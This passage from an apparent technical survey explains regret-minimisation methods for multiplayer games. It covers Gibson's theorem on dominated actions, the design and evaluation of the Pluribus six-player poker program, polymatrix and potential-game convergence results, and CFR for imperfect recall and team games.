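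In game trees, Gibson's theorem needs two further conditions. The opponents must keep reaching the information set often enough, and cases where no action has positive regret must become rare. The theorem applies to the current strategies, and their average can still be dominated. Suppose A yields 4 against a and 0 against b, B yields the reverse, and C always yields 3. Alternating between (A, a) and (B, b) leaves no regret, but the average strategy, an even mixture of A and B, yields only 2 against any opposing strategy, so C dominates it.

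Avoiding dominated actions was enough to do well in two-player Kuhn poker. Gibson tested a strategy that never folds a king, never calls with a jack, never opens by betting a queen, and otherwise acts at random. It broke even against three equilibrium strategies and had the best overall result in a six-strategy tournament. In hold'em, however, few actions other than obvious errors, such as folding the best hand, are provably dominated.

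Because the theorem is about current strategies, Gibson proposed not storing the average strategy when there are more than two players, which halves the memory. In three-player limit hold'em, the current strategy after 5 days of computation did better than the average strategy after 20 days. The average strategy from that computation had already won the three-player events of the 2012 Annual Computer Poker Competition, by 28 ± 5 mbb/g in the event scored by total winnings.

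### Pluribus

*Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) describes Pluribus, the first program to beat elite professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em. Each player starts every hand with 100 big blinds. Like Libratus, Pluribus combines a precomputed blueprint strategy for the whole game with re-solving during play.

The program computed the blueprint with external-sampling Monte Carlo CFR, using an abstraction with 200 groups of hands in each betting round after the first and between 1 and 14 raise sizes. It applied linear discounting every 10 minutes for the first 400 minutes. After 200 minutes, it began pruning. In 95% of iterations, it skipped actions with a regret below −300 million, except on the river and where the action ended the hand. It never let a regret fall below −310 million, so it could quickly return to an action that improved. Pruning matters more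 with six players because good players fold most hands early, and pruning lets each group's strategy concentrate on the hands still in play.

Because no theorem showed that the average strategy was better than the current one, the program computed an average only for the first round. For later rounds it averaged snapshots of the current strategy, taken every 200 minutes, which saved nearly half the memory. The computation took eight days on a 64-core server, or 12,400 core-hours. Brown and Sandholm estimated the cost at about $144 at cloud prices. Libratus had used over a thousand times as much processor time.

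During play, Pluribus follows the blueprint in the first round unless an opponent raises by an unusual amount with at most four players left. From the flop on, it always searches:

- It uses unsafe re-solving from the beginning of the current betting round, assuming that the opponents have so far followed its own computed strategy. This made the search about four times as fast, because Pluribus could ignore hands that would already have folded.
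- It keeps its own earlier actions in the round fixed for the hand it holds, but lets the opponents' strategies change from the start of the round. This makes it less vulnerable if an opponent has departed from the assumed strategy.
- At the depth limit, Pluribus chooses a strategy for the rest of the hand just as its opponents do, unlike in the earlier two-player version of this search. The four options are the blueprint, or the blueprint with the probability of folding, calling or raising multiplied by five.
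- It solves the result with linear CFR and plays the strategy of the last iteration, in case the average still contains poor actions from early on.

A search took between 1 and 33 seconds on two ordinary processors, with no GPU.

Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus in two formats, and used AIVAT to reduce the effect of luck.

| | Five humans, one Pluribus | One human, five copies of Pluribus |
|---|---|---|
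| Humans | 13 professionals, five at a time | Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson |
| Hands | 10,000 over 12 days | 5,000 each |
| Pluribus's win rate (mbb/g) | 47.7 | 32.7 |
| Standard error (mbb/g) | 25.0 | 14.9 |
| One-sided p-value | 0.028 | 0.014 |

Every participant had won at least a million dollars at poker. The copies of Pluribus could not collude, because they did not adapt their play or know who was at the table. Elias lost 40 milli-big-blinds per game (standard error 22) and Ferguson lost 25 (standard error 20), so the result against Ferguson alone is not statistically significant.

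The evidence for Pluribus is weaker than for Libratus. The 95% interval for the first format runs from about −1 to 97 mbb/g, so the result is significant only in a one-sided test. The agreement between the two formats makes the result convincing. Neither format measures how much a group of opponents could win by studying Pluribus's strategy.

### Why use CFR without a guarantee?

Brown and Sandholm argue that no solution concept is clearly the right goal for a six-player game, so they aimed to build a program that consistently beats strong humans rather than to find an equilibrium. They cite theoretical support for CFR, saying that its average regret falls to zero in any finite game and that it removes dominated actions, though they state the second result without Gibson's conditions. They also had practical evidence, since CFR had already produced winning three-player programs.

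MacQueen and Wright later offered an explanation for why regret minimisation works in poker with more than two players. In a *polymatrix* game, each player plays a separate two-player game against every opponent and adds up the payoffs. If the total over all players is constant, low regret leads to a Nash equilibrium, as it does in two-player zero-sum games. With n players, the average strategies from a coarse correlated equilibrium with error ε form a Nash equilibrium with error at most nε.

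Such an equilibrium can still be unsafe. In one of MacQueen and Wright's examples, Player 1 relaxes while Players 2 and 3 attack each other. If only one attacker switches to Player 1, that attacker gains nothing, because the other then hits them undefended. If both switch, Player 1 loses twice the value of an attack. MacQueen and Wright therefore add a second condition, that equilibria of the whole game must also be nearly equilibria of each two-player part. If a game is close to one that meets both conditions, a strategy learned in self-play cannot do much worse against new opponents than in training. Their experiments on Leduc poker suggest that regret minimisation ends up in a region of the game where this is true. Nobody has shown the same for six-player hold'em.

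### Potential games

In *potential games*, which can have any number of players, low regret does not guarantee a Nash equilibrium. These games have a single function Φ of everyone's actions such that when one player alone changes strategy, that player's payoff changes by exactly as much as Φ. The simplest case is a game in which everyone has the same payoff. Whether regret matching reaches a Nash equilibrium in potential games was an open question for two decades.

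*Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in potential games, RM+ comes within ε of a Nash equilibrium after on the order of 1/ε⁴ iterations. Regret matching can take exponentially many iterations in the number of actions, even with two players who have the same payoff and start by choosing uniformly.

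For alternating updates, the 1/ε⁴ follows from the exact formula for the improvement from an RM+ update. If a player could gain g by a best response, the update adds g to the best action's total and raises the player's payoff by at least g²/S′, where S′ is the sum of the new totals. Φ rises by the same amount. Since S′ grows no faster than √T and Φ is bounded, the sum of g² over T iterations is at most of order √T. The average of g² is then at most of order 1/√T, so in some iteration g is at most of order T^(−1/4), and bringing g down to ε takes at most on the order of 1/ε⁴ iterations.

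Regret matching lacks this property, because the best action's total regret may be far below zero. Adding g to that total then leaves the action's probability at zero, and the payoff need not improve at all. Anagnostides and colleagues construct a game in which the players stall while the regret of the only good action climbs back to zero, and each stall lasts much longer than the one before.

Meanwhile, regret matching's average regret falls at the usual 1/√T rate, so the joint play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium quickly. The result is the first proof that RM+ can be exponentially faster than regret matching in the worst case. It does not explain why RM+ is faster in poker, because poker is not a potential game.

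### Players who forget and players in teams

CFR's decomposition also needs perfect recall, which many poker programs violate by the way they group hands. *No-Regret Learning in Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Recall* (2012) proves that CFR still minimises regret in some games where players forget, which it calls *well-formed*. In these games, when a player forgets what distinguished several situations, the play that can follow each of them has the same structure. The paper also bounds the average regret for a looser class, in which the structures match only approximately.

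Teams create the same difficulty. Bridge partners share a payoff but cannot see each other's cards, so a single player representing both would have to forget one hand whenever it played from the other. Carminati and colleagues treat the two problems as equivalent.

Without perfect recall, some useful strategies can't be described by giving a probability for each action at each information set. Suppose two teammates each choose heads or tails, and an opponent guesses. The team wins if the teammates match and the opponent guesses the other side. If they toss a coin beforehand to agree on a side, they win half the time. If each tosses a separate coin, they win only a quarter of the time, and no other independent strategies guarantee more. CFR learns separately at each information set, so it can produce only independent strategies.

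Carminati and colleagues restore perfect recall by converting the game into a *belief game*, in which a team's decision covers all the hands its members might hold. Any two-player method can solve the belief game, but that game may be exponentially larger than the original. They therefore merge its repeated parts into a more compact graph and extend CFR to run on it. The graph grows exponentially only with k, a measure of the information that teammates hold but cannot share. In their experiments, the method was much faster than earlier ones when k was small.

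Heymann and Lanctot (2025), in *Learning in Games with Progressive Hiding*, model their algorithm on teaching a child a card game with the cards face up. It first lets teammates use information they should not have, then penalises strategies that depend on it. With the extra information, the game has enough recall for CFR to apply. They tested the algorithm mainly on cooperative games, where it notably improved results in several settings, and suggest that it could also help in competitive games such as poker.
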